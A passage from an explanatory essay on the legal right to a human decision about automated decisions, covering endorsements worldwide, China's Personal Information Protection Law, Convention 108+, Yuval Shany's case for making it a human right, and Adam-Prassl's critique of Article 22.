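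The survey finds that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some version of the right. These and the other political bodies that have endorsed it govern most of the world's population. But many of these governments did so through ethical guidelines, which can be much weaker than laws. The American endorsements include the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that proposes letting people opt out of automated decisions in favour of a human.

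American statutes tend to address either the lack of an explanation or the lack of a human decision, but not both. Lenders must explain a refusal by naming the features behind it, while California's new rule on corroborating dismissals concerns who decides. A worker and a loan applicant could therefore have quite different grounds for complaint about the same kind of software.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives people two rights, according to an article for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI by Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. If a decision significantly affects a person's rights and interests, she can demand an explanation, and she can reject the decision if it was made solely by automated means. She could presumably do both, first asking how the system reached its decision and then rejecting it.

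The Council of Europe's updated data protection convention, Convention 108+ (2018), instead protects a person from significant decisions based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". Shany counts this as a right to a human decision, but read literally, it is a right to be heard. The conversational system that granted the loan after finding the merger letter arguably took the applicant's views into consideration with no human involved. Whether that is enough depends on whether a machine can consider someone's views at all, which Fuller's and Waldron's arguments left open. Lawmakers in 2018 probably did not have such a system in mind, and a court could still decide that only a human can do what the convention requires.

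By December 2023, 31 of the 38 states needed to bring Convention 108+ into force had ratified it. An African Union convention that includes a right to a human decision took effect that June, after 15 states adopted it.

### The reasons lawmakers give

Shany has studied how lawmakers justify the right in preambles, drafting records and explanatory reports. Lawmakers worry that automated decisions may be arbitrary or discriminatory, that nobody is accountable for them, and that they lack democratic legitimacy. They also object that people cannot take part in such decisions, and that it is incompatible with human dignity for a system without empathy to judge a person by her "data shadow", a phrase the Commission used in 1990 that is still in use.

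A good explanation would do more to address concerns about arbitrariness and discrimination than concerns about participation or empathy. Lawmakers have both kinds of concern, so it makes sense that so many ask for human involvement as well as information. Support for the right to a human decision may therefore shrink as systems become easier to explain and test, and the argument for it would then depend more on dignity and accountability.

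Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, thinks this right is on its way to becoming a human right in international law. That would be a large step, because human rights belong to everyone, cannot be taken away because of a person's status or conduct, and impose duties on states, including a duty to protect people from companies. Shany compares the right with earlier human rights, whose supporters made moral claims, analysed a problem that the right would address, and showed broad political support. He finds plenty of moral claims and analysis of the problem in the lawmakers' reasons for the right. They have said less about broad support across nations, but he expects that to change as more countries adopt the right.

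He calls his criteria mostly descriptive. They show how lawmakers have justified new human rights, which helps predict which proposed rights will succeed. They don't show that a person is wronged when a machine decides her case and she is given full reasons. The number of laws is also weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, since the 1995 directive drew on the French act and the GDPR drew on the directive. Lawmakers may have copied a provision without reconsidering the reasons for it.

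A new right might be unnecessary if existing treaties already contain a right to a human decision. Shany thinks it is difficult to find one there, because this right is harder to connect with privacy, freedom of expression or due process than other digital rights are. In *How far can you go?*, Shany (2025) asks more generally whether there are meaningful limits to how far judges and other interpreters can stretch existing treaties to cover digital rights. Due process may be the most natural source of a right to a human judge, but someone who believes that a well-designed machine could provide notice, a fair hearing and an impartial decision will not find that right there. Showing that she is wrong would require a further argument about what a hearing is.

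A human right also has to work for people who don't want it, such as the gambler. People can choose not to use a right they cannot lose, just as someone with a right to speak may stay silent. But a ban on machine decisions would leave the gambler no choice, and Shany acknowledges that existing laws differ on whether to impose one and on how much human involvement they require. Governments writing a treaty would have to settle both questions, and they might all support "a human decision" but disagree about what that requires.

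Adam-Prassl starts from the same right in Article 22 and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He finds that the right fails at every purpose proposed for it, and he wants the law to stop protecting human decisions and foster human agency by other means. He thinks keeping humans in the loop is not enough to do this. The distinction is useful for the applicant with the cancelled standing order, who needs a way to get the merger letter considered and the power to have the result changed if the letter matters. A law could guarantee both without specifying who reads the letter.

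Such a law would also be easier to apply as people and machines increasingly decide together. The ICML survey warns that in some cases it is already unclear whether a decision counts as human or AI, and that hybrid decision-makers will make the distinction harder to draw. If an officer and a system exchange twenty questions before refusing a loan, a court may be unable to say whether a human made the decision. The court could still require the bank to explain what the system contributed, and check whether anyone could have changed the result when the applicant produced the letter.
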